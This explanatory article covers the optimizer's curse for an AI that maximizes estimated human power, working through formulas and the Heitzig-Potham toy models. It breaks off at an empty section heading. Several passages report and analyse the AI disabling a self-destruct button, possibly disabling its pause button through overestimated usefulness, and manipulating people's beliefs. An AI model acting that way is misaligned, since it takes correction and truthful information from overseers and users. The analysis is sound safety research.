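# The optimizer's curse when an AI maximizes its own estimate of human power

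## An AI that aims to increase human power, and how it estimates that power

Human empowerment is a proposed goal for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI with this goal tries to increase human power, meaning people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, rather than work out what they want and deliver it. No sensor records this power, so the AI has to predict how much people could attain after each action open to it, and choose by those predictions. Some predictions will be too high, and an AI that picks the action with the highest prediction will tend to pick an overestimated one. Because of this effect, called the optimizer's curse, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when each estimate is right on average.

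Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham developed the proposal in two papers. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines a first metric and tests it in a small simulated world. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) rebuilds the metric from axioms, which are stated requirements that an acceptable measure of power should meet.

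In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a related measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. It is a channel capacity, the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of actions can carry into later states of the world. This measure does not depend on goals, so an assistant that maximizes it on a person's behalf can serve that person badly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case with four possible goals and three time steps, in which an assistant can either make the goals reachable or give the person a board of seven switches that are irrelevant to all of them. The switchboard scores 9 bits and the other option about 3.7, so the assistant picks the switchboard and the person can attain none of the goals. The broader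 approach has nonetheless been applied to language models. *Empower*, the training method in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard coding questions by an average of 192% over a conventionally fine-tuned assistant.

### Why power and not reward

The usual design has an AI maximize a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. Heitzig and Potham list over-optimizing badly chosen rewards among the main risks from AI. One alternative is the assistance game, in which the AI starts out uncertain about a person's utility function and learns it through interaction. Heitzig and Potham object that this assumes a true utility function that the AI could identify, whereas people's goals change and their behavior is not enough to determine those goals. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues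 (2024) argue similarly that people may pursue their goals suboptimally or not know what their goals are.

An AI that aims to increase human power doesn't have to guess what people want. It needs to know what they could bring about, which depends mostly on how the world works. Heitzig and Potham also expect the goal to produce several kinds of good conduct without separate rules. In one of their toy models, a person gives wrong commands 10% of the time, and the AI asks for confirmation once before it acts. In another, for most settings, the AI leaves its pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. It is debatable whether this second result is desirable, and Heitzig and Potham leave the question open. They present the approach as a hypothesis, saying it "might be" safer than reward maximization, and ask for independent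 red-teaming.

### One person's power

The AI does all its calculations inside its world model, which represents how the world and the people in it respond to actions. The model contains states (complete descriptions of a situation), the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A goal is a set of states. For example, the goal "the room is clean" is the set of all states in which the room is clean.

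The first quantity is goal-attainment capability, C. It measures how well person h, starting in state s, would attain goal g if h were pursuing it. C equals 1 if s already satisfies the goal, and 0 if the process has ended without it. In any other state,

C_h(s, g) = γ_h · E[C_h(s′, g)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states, assuming that h pursues g and everyone else, including the AI, acts as the model predicts. C is the probability that the person would reach the goal, reduced for each step it takes. The discount factor γ_h, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of this reduction. With γ_h = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of about 0.90. With γ_h = 0.5, the same goal has a capability of about 0.001, so a small γ_h makes the AI favor goals that people can reach soon. The axioms do not fully determine this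 formula, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one that fits.

Individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all of a person's possible goals:

I_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_h(s, g)^ζ

To calculate a person's power, the AI raises each capability to an exponent ζ (zeta), adds the results over all goals, and takes the logarithm to base 2. The result is in bits. A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, so doubling the number of goals adds one bit. The exponent must be larger than 1, which expresses a preference for reliability. With ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favor, a goal that the person has an even chance of attaining contributes a quarter as much to the sum as a certain one.

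A small example shows the effect. Let ζ = 2, ignore delay, and suppose that the present state satisfies none of the goals.

| Situation | Capabilities | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person can attain either of two goals for certain | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| The person chooses between two coin tosses, each over its own pair of goals | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 bits |
| One goal comes true whatever the person does, the other never | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
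| A coin toss decides between two goals, whatever the person does | ½, ½ | ½ | −1 bit |

The last row gives a negative amount of power, which has no everyday meaning. Heitzig and Potham interpret it as the opposite of the first row, with chance deciding everything instead of the person. The value ζ = 2 places the two cases equally far from zero.

The example does not satisfy coverage, one of the 2026 axioms, which requires that every state satisfy at least one possible goal and so prevents power from falling below zero. Adding a third goal that the present state already satisfies changes the first and last rows to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the coverage axiom, so power in their version can be negative, and it falls to minus infinity when a person can attain none of the goals.

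C depends on what a person would actually do, so the person's mistakes lower it. Suppose the AI can offer a menu of any length, where each item leads to a different goal, and the person picks the right item often but not always. A longer menu adds goals but also mistakes. Heitzig and Potham model the person as choosing each item with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, at a rate β_h, and find that power peaks at about (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1) items. For β_h = 3 and ζ = 2, the peak is at 19 items, which gives the person 2.4 bits of power. A menu of 100 items gives the same person only 1.5 bits, while someone who always picked the right item would get 6.6 bits.

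### Everyone's power, now and later

An AI that looked after one person's power could take it from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how this happens: the assistant shifts toward actions that raise its user's empowerment and lower a bystander's. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine the power of all people into a present aggregate, P:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h(s))

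A person with I bits of power contributes a shortfall of 2^(−ξ·I), which shrinks toward zero as their power grows. With ξ = 1, somebody with 0 bits contributes 1, somebody with 1 bit contributes ½, and somebody with 10 bits contributes about 0.001. The formula adds up the shortfalls, and the minus sign turns a small total into a high score. The parameter ξ (xi) is the inequality aversion. The larger it is, the more a gain to people with little power counts compared with a gain to people with a lot. P is useful for comparing states, but its absolute value is hard to interpret. For example, two people with 1 bit each give P = 0 at ξ = 1.

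The last quantity, long-term power L, covers the future as well. Write s_t for the state t steps from now:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ_t γ_r^t · 2^(−η·P(s_t)))^ρ]

This step applies the previous construction across time. Each moment has a shortfall, 2^(−η·P). The formula adds up these shortfalls over one possible future, using the AI's discount factor γ_r to give later moments less weight. It then raises the sum to the power ρ, averages over all the futures possible under the model, and takes the negative logarithm.

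The parameter η (eta) penalizes uneven histories. With η = 1 and two equally weighted moments, a P of 1 at both gives a sum of ½ + ½ = 1. If P is 0 at first and 2 afterwards, the average P is the same but the sum is 1 + ¼ = 1.25, which is worse. A larger ρ (rho) similarly penalizes uncertainty. At ρ = 1, a sure sum of 1 and an even gamble between 0.5 and 1.5 count the same, while at ρ = 2 the gamble counts as 1.25 and the sure sum still counts as 1. Setting ρ = 1 also simplifies computation, because the AI can then work out L for a state from the L of the states that may follow it.

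To rate an action, the AI averages over the states the action may lead to, using the same logarithmic scale. It then chooses an action at random, with higher-rated actions more likely to be chosen.

### What the AI has to supply

None of these numbers comes from a measurement. To compute them the AI needs four things.

- Transition probabilities. For every state and every combination of actions, the model has to give the chance of each next state.
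- A model of how people act given a goal. This covers their habits, their mistakes, the social norms they follow and what they expect of one another. Heitzig and Potham do not always want this part to be realistic. In the 2025 version the AI assumes that people prepare for the worst action it has not ruled out, and the authors chose that assumption because it gives the AI a reason to make binding promises.
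- A set of possible goals. Language models might supply it, since they have absorbed a great deal about what people in general care about. How finely the set divides goals affects the result, because a goal listed in many variants enters the sum many times. One way around this is to let every state of the model count as a goal.
- The AI's own future policy, that is, its rule for choosing actions later on. A person's chance of attaining a goal often depends on whether the AI will help.

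The fourth item makes the calculation circular, because capability depends on the AI's policy, the policy depends on L, and L depends on capability. In a small world where no state ever recurs, the AI can start from the final states and work backward, so that each step uses only numbers it already has. In larger worlds, it needs learned approximations. Heitzig and Potham propose learning human behavior first, then learning the power values and the AI's policy together. They expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less sure about the second.

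The method was tested in a gridworld, a board of cells where a simulated robot and a simulated human move about. A locked door separated the human from part of the board, and every open cell counted as a possible goal for the human. The settings were ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and 0.99 for both discount factors. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without any information about which cell the human wanted to reach. This is evidence that the objective of increasing human power can produce helpful behavior, since the robot wasn't rewarded for any of those steps. It gives little evidence about how the method handles a faulty world model, because the robot learned in the same simple world it later acted in.

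### Estimated and true power

Outside a gridworld, the AI's model differs from the world. The goal set and the parameters ζ, ξ, η, ρ, γ_h and γ_r are choices that someone may make well or badly, but they don't predict anything. The other inputs are predictions of what follows from an action, what people would do, and what the AI itself will do later. True human power is the value the same formulas would give if the real probabilities and behavior replaced the predicted ones. The AI aims to raise true human power but can only compute the estimate based on its predictions.

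The same holds for actions. An action's estimated power effect is the change in human power that the AI's model predicts from it, and its true power effect is the change it would really cause. Suppose a person can attain one goal for certain, which gives them 0 bits of power, and the AI considers unlocking a door to make a second goal attainable. The door always opens in the model, so the estimated effect is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the real door jams half the time, the true effect with ζ = 2 is log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits, and the AI has overestimated the effect by 0.68 bits. The AI can also underestimate an effect, for instance when its model includes a jam that does not exist.

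Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their guarantees hold for the modeled human, and for the actual human only as far as the model is accurate. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models, leading to "wishful thinking", especially about human behavior. They also worry that the metric itself may miss something important about power, a problem that even a perfect world model would not fix.

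Experience corrects some of the errors, but slowly and unevenly. If the door jams, the AI can observe this and update its model. Most of the sum in the formula for I, however, concerns goals that the person does not have. For each of these, C depends on how likely the person would be to take each action if they had that goal, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that these probabilities cannot be obtained from records of what people actually did.

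## Why the action with the highest estimate is usually overestimated

An AI that picks the action with the highest estimated effect on human power tends to overestimate that action's effect, even if its errors cancel out over all the actions it considers. This is because overestimated actions are more likely to have high estimates, and so to be picked. For the same reason, a student's best grade out of ten exams is a poor prediction of the eleventh, since the best grade was probably partly due to luck.

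### The theorem

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved that this happens even when each estimate is right on average. For each action i, let V_i be the estimated power effect and μ_i the true one. The estimate is unbiased if, whatever the true effects are, the average of V_i over all possible errors equals μ_i. Let c be the action with the highest estimate, which the AI chooses, and let b be the action with the highest true effect. The disappointment is V_c − μ_c, and according to the theorem its average is zero or more:

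E[V_c − μ_c] ≥ 0

The proof takes one line:

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left inequality holds because b has the highest true effect, so μ_b is at least as large as μ_c. The right inequality holds because c has the highest estimate, so V_c is at least as large as V_b. The difference V_b − μ_b is the error in the estimate of b. The true effects alone determine which action is b, so this error averages zero. The disappointment is always at least as large as this error, so the average disappointment can't be negative.

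The proof does not require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the average overestimate is exactly zero only if the best action gets the highest estimate every time. If another action gets a higher estimate, even occasionally, the average is positive. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, relate the effect to overfitting in machine learning, where the model that best fits the training data tends to do worse on new data.

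Plans with several choices have the same problem. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a 2026 blog post also titled *The optimizer’s curse*, describes a decision tree in which chance first leads to one of several situations. In each situation, the decision-maker estimates the payoffs of two options and takes the higher one. Averaging those higher estimates over the situations overstates the value of the tree. Long-term power L has a similar structure, because its value in a given state depends on what the AI would choose from then on.

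### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of exactly 0. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, and all of it is disappointment. With more options the figure grows, though ever more slowly:

| Number of equally good options | Average disappointment (in standard deviations of the error) |
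|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | about 4.9 |

If the errors have a standard deviation of half a bit, an AI choosing among 1,000 equally good actions will overestimate its choice by about 1.6 bits.

The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option then has the highest estimate more often. Smith and Winkler also calculated the average disappointment for three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but their simulation contained an error. The corrected values in Smith and Winkler (2007) are larger and fall more slowly as Δ grows. The average disappointment is 0.54 at Δ = 1, not 0.22, and 0.21 at Δ = 2, not 0.05. The wrong values still appear elsewhere, for example in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019). They match the average amount by which the winner's estimate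 exceeds the true value of the best option. The difference of 0.32 at Δ = 1 is the average loss from sometimes picking a worse option.

The optimizer's curse comes from errors that differ between actions, so errors that all estimates share matter less. Suppose an AI chooses between two equally good options, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the AI overestimates the option it chooses by half a unit on average. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the AI overestimates its chosen option half the time and underestimates it half the time. The average error is then zero, because a shared error doesn't affect which option the AI chooses.

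### How much of the estimated gain is real

Suppose an AI compares 100 actions. Their true power effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ = 1 bit, and the errors in its estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of σ = 1 bit. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²) ≈ 1.41 bits. The highest of the 100 estimates is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.5 bits, but the true effect of that action averages only about 1.8 bits above the mean.

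To see why, measure everything from the mean, so that V = μ + e, where e is the error. Now look for a number k that makes the remainder μ − kV uncorrelated with V. The covariance of μ and V is τ², because e has nothing to do with μ, and the variance of V is τ² + σ². So k has to satisfy τ² − k(τ² + σ²) = 0, which gives

k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Uncorrelated normal variables are also independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the value of V, and the expected true effect of an action with estimate V is kV. This also holds for the action with the highest estimate, since the estimates of the other actions carry no information about its error. The classic remedy for the curse, Bayesian shrinkage, is to multiply the estimated gain by k, the share of it that is real on average.

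The next table keeps τ at 1 bit and the number of actions at 100.

| Error σ | Winner's estimate above the mean | Winner's true effect above the mean | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 2.5 bits | 2.5 bits | 100% |
| 0.5 bits | 2.8 bits | 2.2 bits | 80% |
| 1 bit | 3.5 bits | 1.8 bits | 50% |
| 2 bits | 5.6 bits | 1.1 bits | 20% |
| 3 bits | 7.9 bits | 0.8 bits | 10% |

As the world model gets worse, the winning action looks better and achieves less.

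Each bit is a doubling, so these gaps are larger than they may seem. An advantage of 3.5 bits means about 12 times as many attainable goals as after an average action, and an advantage of 1.8 bits means about 3.4 times as many.

### When the highest estimate is still the best choice

The overestimate doesn't mean that the AI should have picked a different action. In the example, the expected true effect is the same multiple k of the estimate for every action, so the action with the highest estimate also has the highest expected true effect. If the AI considers 1,000 actions instead of 100, the winner's estimate rises to 4.6 bits above the mean and its true effect to 2.3 bits, so the true effect and the overestimate each grow by half a bit. Gelman makes the same point about decision trees, where the estimate is too optimistic but the decisions need not be bad.

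In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call the loss from not picking the best option regret, and show that the disappointment equals the regret plus the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. They also compared several ways of correcting the winner's estimate in simulated experiments with two treatments, and found that no method was best for every purpose. When the treatments were equally good, the least biased method was cross-fitting, which picks a winner on one half of the data, estimates its value on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. When the treatments differed a lot, it was best not to correct the estimate at all.

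Correcting for overestimation can make an AI's forecast less biased but its choices worse. Choosing without a correction gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed. Splitting the data to correct the estimate makes the comparison between treatments noisier. By their formula, with 50 people per treatment and a true difference of half a standard deviation, an experimenter picks the worse treatment 0.6% of the time using all the data and 3.9% of the time using half of it.

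So selection only does harm if some assumption of the example fails. These are the ones that matter most:

- Equally large errors. A very noisy estimate can come out on top by luck, ahead of a lower but more accurate estimate of a better action.
- Normal errors. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true effects, an extremely high estimate may be mostly error.
- Errors unrelated to the true effects. If the model overestimates the harmful actions in particular, choosing by its estimates favors harm.
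- No well-understood alternative. The AI often knows quite accurately what happens if it does nothing, so it compares an uncertain estimate with a nearly certain one.

The last of these can do harm even if the AI ranks all the other actions correctly. Suppose the average action has no effect on human power apart from a known loss of 2.5 bits from acting at all. Before subtracting that loss, the highest estimate among the 100 actions is 3.5 bits, so the AI expects a net gain of about 1 bit and acts. The action's true effect is 1.8 bits, so people end up with about 0.7 bits less power than if the AI had done nothing.

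Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example of errors that depend on the true effects. A decision-maker sets a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises steadily to a peak and then drops sharply to zero at a dose of 1. The decision-maker has unlimited noiseless data but fits a straight line through zero. If the peak is 1 and lies at a dose of 0.9, the fitted line predicts a benefit of 0.95 at the full dose, so the decision-maker chooses the full dose and gets no benefit. The line fits well on average across all doses, with a mean squared error of about 0.03, but its largest errors are where its predictions are highest. More data of the same kind would not correct them.

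### Two problems that are easy to confuse with the curse

Heitzig and Potham worry about model error, and also that the metric may leave out part of what power is. They want the AI to maximize only softly, partly because full maximization could push the missing part into an undesirable state. They recommend setting the degree of maximization, β_r, with both dangers in mind.

A perfect world model would remove the optimizer's curse, because σ would be zero and every estimate would equal the true effect, but it would not fix problems with the metric itself. For example, Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave when accurate beliefs would make it harder for those people to attain their goals. A better world model would make the AI better at this. It is debatable whether such manipulation is a fault of the metric, since it happens only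 when it raises measured power, and Heitzig and Potham do not settle the question. They also did not investigate people's ability to influence the power of others, which many would consider part of power.

Flaws in the metric and errors in the model can add up. Let W be an action's effect on power in the full sense, D the part of its score that comes from the metric's flaws, and e the model's error. The AI's estimate gives only their sum, W + D + e. If the three are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1 bit, then by the same derivation as before, only a third of the winner's estimated gain is, on average, a gain in W. A perfect world model would remove e and raise the share to a half, but raising it further would require a better metric.

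The other source of confusion is the winner's curse in auctions, which Thaler (1988) traces to a 1971 description by three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Several companies bid for the right to drill on land that is worth the same to all of them. Each relies on its own experts, whose estimates are right on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the land's value and may pay too much. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* reports experiments in which the effect depended on how uncertain the value was and how many bidders took part, much as the optimizer's curse depends on the size of the errors and the number of options.

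The perfect-model test does not distinguish the optimizer's curse from the winner's curse, because a company that knew the true value of what it was bidding on would not overpay either. The difference is that in an auction many bidders estimate the value of one object, while an AI that maximizes human power estimates the value of many options itself, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse even without rivals. The research literature often uses "winner's curse" for both.

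### Recent work on data-driven decisions

Like such an AI, companies and public agencies increasingly fit a model to data and take the action with the highest estimate. Xu, Thomadsen and Zhang (2025), in *The Winner's Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, show in theory that this makes evaluations systematically too optimistic, and name product tests, pricing and targeted marketing as areas that use this approach. Bastani and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers deal with the problem and found 55 papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, used it to choose a policy and reported an improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement was itself a model prediction, and 35 of those 53 used the same model to choose and evaluate the policy.

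Choosing with one model and evaluating with another, trained on separate data, brings the average disappointment to zero if both give independent, unbiased estimates. Bastani and colleagues show that this safeguard can fail when the models share a bias. In a simplified example, an agency assigns refugees to one of two towns. Some characteristic of a person (say, language skills) helps equally in both, so reassigning people achieves nothing. But nearly all past refugees went to town B, so the data hardly show whether the characteristic helps in both towns or only in B. Regularization, a standard technique for keeping a model's coefficients small, divides the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model therefore predicts that people with weak language skills would do better in town A. A second model trained on fresh data divides the effect the same way and predicts the same nonexistent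 gain.

Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee placement in the United States to see how large the effect can be in a realistic setting. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 more to 43 places. A refugee's chance of finding work depended on the person and on the place, but not on how well the two matched, so with every place full, no assignment could raise overall employment. The models still predicted gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range reported in published studies of real refugee placement. This doesn't prove the published gains false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the developers of one of the methods produced new estimates that don't depend on predicted outcomes, to give stronger evidence for their gains.

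*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), by the same three researchers, changes how the policy is chosen. The method weighs a policy's estimated gain against the chance that a later statistical test will confirm that gain. The policy whose gain is easiest to confirm stays close to existing practice and makes a small improvement. Any further increase in the expected gain makes it harder to confirm.

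Both this method and the new refugee estimates rely on a check that doesn't require a model of outcomes. It does require that past decisions were partly random, with known probabilities. The evaluator looks only at cases in which the past decision matched the new policy, and gives more weight to those in which that decision was unlikely. The result is unbiased, though in the refugee simulation it was too noisy to reveal that the predicted gains were false. An AI that maximizes softly would meet the randomness requirement, since it chooses at random with probabilities it knows. But the check also requires an observed outcome, and nobody can observe whether people would have attained goals they don't have.

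## Where estimates of human power go wrong

An estimate of human power depends on several predictions. An error in one of them does the most harm when it grows with the estimate, because the action that looks best is then also the most overestimated. Errors in predicting how well people choose can grow with the estimate like this.

### How well people choose

In Heitzig and Potham's menu example, where the AI decides how many options to offer a person, β_h measures how well the person chooses. With ζ = 2, a menu of k items gives the person this many bits of power:

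I = log₂ k + 2 · log₂ [e^β_h / (e^β_h + k − 1)]

The fraction in brackets is the probability of picking the right item. A longer menu raises the first term and lowers the second. In the next table, the person's true β_h is 3, but the AI believes it is 5.

| Items on the menu | AI's estimate | True power | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 bits | 0.86 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 19 | 3.92 bits | 2.40 bits | 1.52 bits |
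| 147 | 5.22 bits | 1.10 bits | 4.12 bits |
| 1,000 | 4.06 bits | −1.36 bits | 5.43 bits |

The AI's estimate of the person's power is highest for a menu of about 147 items, so it offers that menu. It estimates that the person will pick the right item half the time and have 5.2 bits of power. The person actually picks the right item 12% of the time and has 1.1 bits, less than half of what a 19-item menu would have provided. A single wrong number caused this error, and its effect is larger for the long menus that the AI chooses.

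Underestimating people reduces their power about as much as overestimating them does. If the true β_h is 5 and the AI estimates it at 3, the AI offers 19 items, and the person gets 3.9 bits instead of a possible 5.2. The loss is 1.3 bits, the same as with the overestimate. But the AI predicted only 2.4 bits this time, so the person gets more than it predicted.

β_h can also vary between situations, since people choose worse when they are tired or overloaded. Heitzig and Potham point out that this gives the AI a reason to bring about situations in which people choose well. It gives the AI just as much reason to bring about situations in which it merely overestimates how well they choose. They suggest estimating β_h from observations, and cite research that classifies mental workload from recordings of brain activity. Any noise in such estimates would add to the optimizer's curse.

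Overestimating people's reliability can also lead an AI to skip the safeguard of asking for confirmation. In Heitzig and Potham's confirmation example, the AI asks once before obeying if a person gives wrong commands 10% of the time and γ_h is 0.99. An AI that believes the error rate is 1% obeys at once, because it estimates that the delay from asking would reduce the person's power more than catching mistakes would increase it. If the true rate is 10%, the AI expects the person to have 0.94 bits of power, but the person has only 0.67. Asking once would have given them 0.89.

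Some errors are deliberate. In the 2025 version, the modeled person prepares for the worst action that the AI has not ruled out. Suppose there are two buttons and two tasks the AI could perform. Unless the AI promises what each button will do, the modeled person sees no difference between them and presses one at random. The AI can then do no better than perform the same task whichever button the person presses, which gives the person 0 bits of power. A promise gives a perfectly rational person 1 bit. But a real person might guess what the buttons do from their layout or from the AI's past behavior. Someone who guesses right 90% of the time has 0.7 bits without any promise, so the promise adds 0.3 bits, not 1, and an AI with this model would make such promises too readily.

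Even a correct β_h may not determine how people behave. In worlds where situations recur, how well a person chooses now depends on how well they expect to choose later. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which a person can stay and receive a reward at every step, or leave for good and receive nothing. Someone who expects to keep choosing well has more to lose by leaving, and so does choose better. If p is the probability of staying, it has to satisfy

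p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_h / (1 − γ_h·p)))

With β_h = 0.275 and γ_h = 0.99, three values of p satisfy the equation: about 73%, 85% and nearly 100%. (The paper's supplement lists 52%, 59% and 72%, which don't satisfy it.) The discounted total of future rewards is about 2.6 at the lowest p and about 100 at the highest. If an AI settles on the highest p when the lowest is true, its picture of the person is far too favorable, even though all its parameters are correct.

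### The dispute over modeling irrationality

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, favors human empowerment as a goal for AI. The discussion around it included the question of whether to leave human mistakes out, since they are so hard to model.

One critic pointed out that fences at the top of stairs, restrictions on dangerous drugs and electrical sockets that keep fingers away from live wires all remove options. A perfectly rational person would gain nothing from them, so an AI that approves of them must have a model of human irrationality. The critic thought such a model would be ill-defined and hard to build, and that building it would involve most of the difficulty of aligning AI.

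The post's author answered that these protections increase empowerment in the long run, because death, disability and addiction take away nearly all of a person's options. On this view, modeling irrationality is generally a mistake. The AI understands what the fence is for even though a small child doesn't, so it should calculate the child's power with its own, better world model.

The answer settles what a fall would do to the child, but not how likely a fall is. Suppose the child has 100 options, the fence removes one of them, and a fall would leave only one. Under the power metric with ξ = η = 1, the fence is worth having if the chance of a fall is above roughly 1 in 10,000. Part of that chance comes from physical causes, such as a slippery step, which a good world model covers. The rest comes from the child's own choices. For drugs, nearly all of the danger comes from choices, so an AI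 that assumes people are perfectly rational would see no reason to restrict drugs.

So the critic is right that the AI needs a model of human mistakes. Without one, its errors would all go in the same direction. In the menu example, its estimate of the person's power would grow without limit as items were added. The post's author is right that the AI should judge consequences by its own knowledge and not by the child's. Heitzig and Potham's measure does both by taking consequences from the world model and choices from the model of the person. To use it, the AI has to predict those choices accurately, including very rare ones.

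### Choices people hardly ever make

Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases the person's power because it gives them another option. If they take it, the only goal they can still achieve is staying alive.

In this example they measure power by the number of options, not in bits. An awake person has x options, and the pill adds v, a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the chance that the person takes the pill in any one time step. For large x and ξη = 1, the AI should provide the pill only if

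p < ((1 − γ_r) / γ_r) · v / x², approximately.

The right side compares a small gain with a large loss. Someone with x options contributes a shortfall of 1/x, and the pill reduces this by about v/x². A coma raises the shortfall from 1/x to 1, and because it is permanent, the loss counts for about 1/(1 − γ_r) time steps. With x = 100 and γ_r = 0.99, p has to be below v in a million. Heitzig and Potham describe the condition as a belief that the person "will most probably not actually take the pill", which sounds much less strict than the formula. The limit also depends on the person's power. With 10 options it is about v in ten thousand, so the AI is more reluctant to give risky things to people with more power.

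No realistic record of one person's behavior could show that the probability is this small. If v = 0.5, the limit is one in two million, and the AI would need about six million time steps without a single case to be 95% confident that the chance is below it. Suppose the true chance is 3 in 100,000, sixty times the limit, and the AI has watched each of many people for 10,000 time steps in which they could have done something similar. About 74% of them will never have done it. An AI that uses the observed frequency as its estimate will put the risk for these people at zero and give them the pill. It expects to raise each one's long-term power by 0.007 bits, but it lowers it by 0.37 bits.

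Assuming a formula for human behavior doesn't solve the problem. Under the exponential rule from the menu example, a person who chooses between a certain success and a useless action picks the useless one with probability 1/(1 + e^β_h). At β_h = 5 this is 0.7%, more than 13,000 times the limit, so the AI would withhold the pill from everyone. The probability falls to the limit of one in two million only when β_h reaches about 14.5. Researchers can fit β_h to data on everyday mistakes, but that data can't show whether the same formula holds for choices that people almost never make.

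Population statistics can do better for familiar dangers. Millions of people own ladders, cars and medicines, and their records can show an average risk of one in a million per day. But a small group can face a risk far above the limit even when the average is below it, and no such records exist for an invention the AI has just made. Withholding everything in doubt also leaves people with less power than they could have. Each item like the pill adds only 0.007 bits, but a hundred of them would raise a person from 100 options to 150, a gain of 0.58 bits.

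### The AI's own usefulness

People's power depends partly on the AI's help, so the AI also has to estimate how much power they would lose without that help. This estimate matters most when the AI decides whether people may switch it off.

In the pause-button example, a person presses the button with probability p whenever possible, and loses d options while the AI is paused. The button itself counts as one more option. For large numbers of options, Heitzig and Potham find that the AI keeps the button enabled roughly as long as

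p · γ_r · d < 1

Suppose a person has 100 options with the AI's help and 90 without it, so d = 10. With p = 0.05 and γ_r = 0.99, the left side is about 0.5, and the AI should keep the button. If the AI wrongly believes the person would have only 75 options without its help, d is 25, the left side is 1.24, and the AI disables the button. With ξη = 1, the button actually raises long-term power by 0.007 bits, but the AI believes the button lowers it by 0.009 bits. Whether people can pause the AI therefore depends on a difference of less than 0.01 bits in either direction.

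These numbers treat d as a count of options, which is how the 2025 paper defines it. The 2026 paper gives power in bits but then calculates as if the figures were counts of options. If power is in bits throughout and ξη = 1, the button adds one bit and so halves the person's shortfall, while a pause multiplies it by 2^d. The condition becomes

p · γ_r · (2^d − 1) < 1

If people lose 10 bits during a pause, the published formula lets the AI keep the button for any p up to about 10%, but the corrected formula does so only up to about 0.1%. Under the corrected formula with p = 0.05, the AI disables the button once it believes that people lose more than 4.4 bits during a pause. If the true loss is 3 bits, overestimating it by 2 bits is enough to make the AI disable a button it should have kept.

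The optimizer's curse makes such an overestimate likely. People's power while the AI is active depends on the actions the AI selects, and the AI tends to overestimate how much power those actions give them. In the earlier example with 100 actions and a standard deviation of 1 bit for both effects and errors, the chosen action on average looks 3.5 bits better than the average action but is really 1.8 bits better. Suppose that pausing the AI is as good for people as an average action, and that the AI knows this. It then believes that d is 3.5 when it is 1.8. At p = 0.1, the left side of the corrected condition is 1.02 by the AI's estimate but actually 0.25, so the optimizer's curse alone makes the AI disable the button. This case is borderline, since the AI would have kept the button at p = 0.05.

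The AI's decision about whether to disable a button that destroys it is even more sensitive to its beliefs about people. Heitzig and Potham calculate a case in which people have 100 options with the AI's help and press the pause button 1% of the time. If they would press the destroy button 0.1% of the time, the AI leaves it enabled as long as they would keep at least about 92 options without the AI. If they would press it 1% of the time, the AI never leaves it enabled. Telling these two rates apart takes hundreds of observations, which nobody can collect because the button works only once.

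An AI that assumed it might fail would put a lower value on its own help. This correction belongs with the other remedies for uncertainty.

### Which goals count

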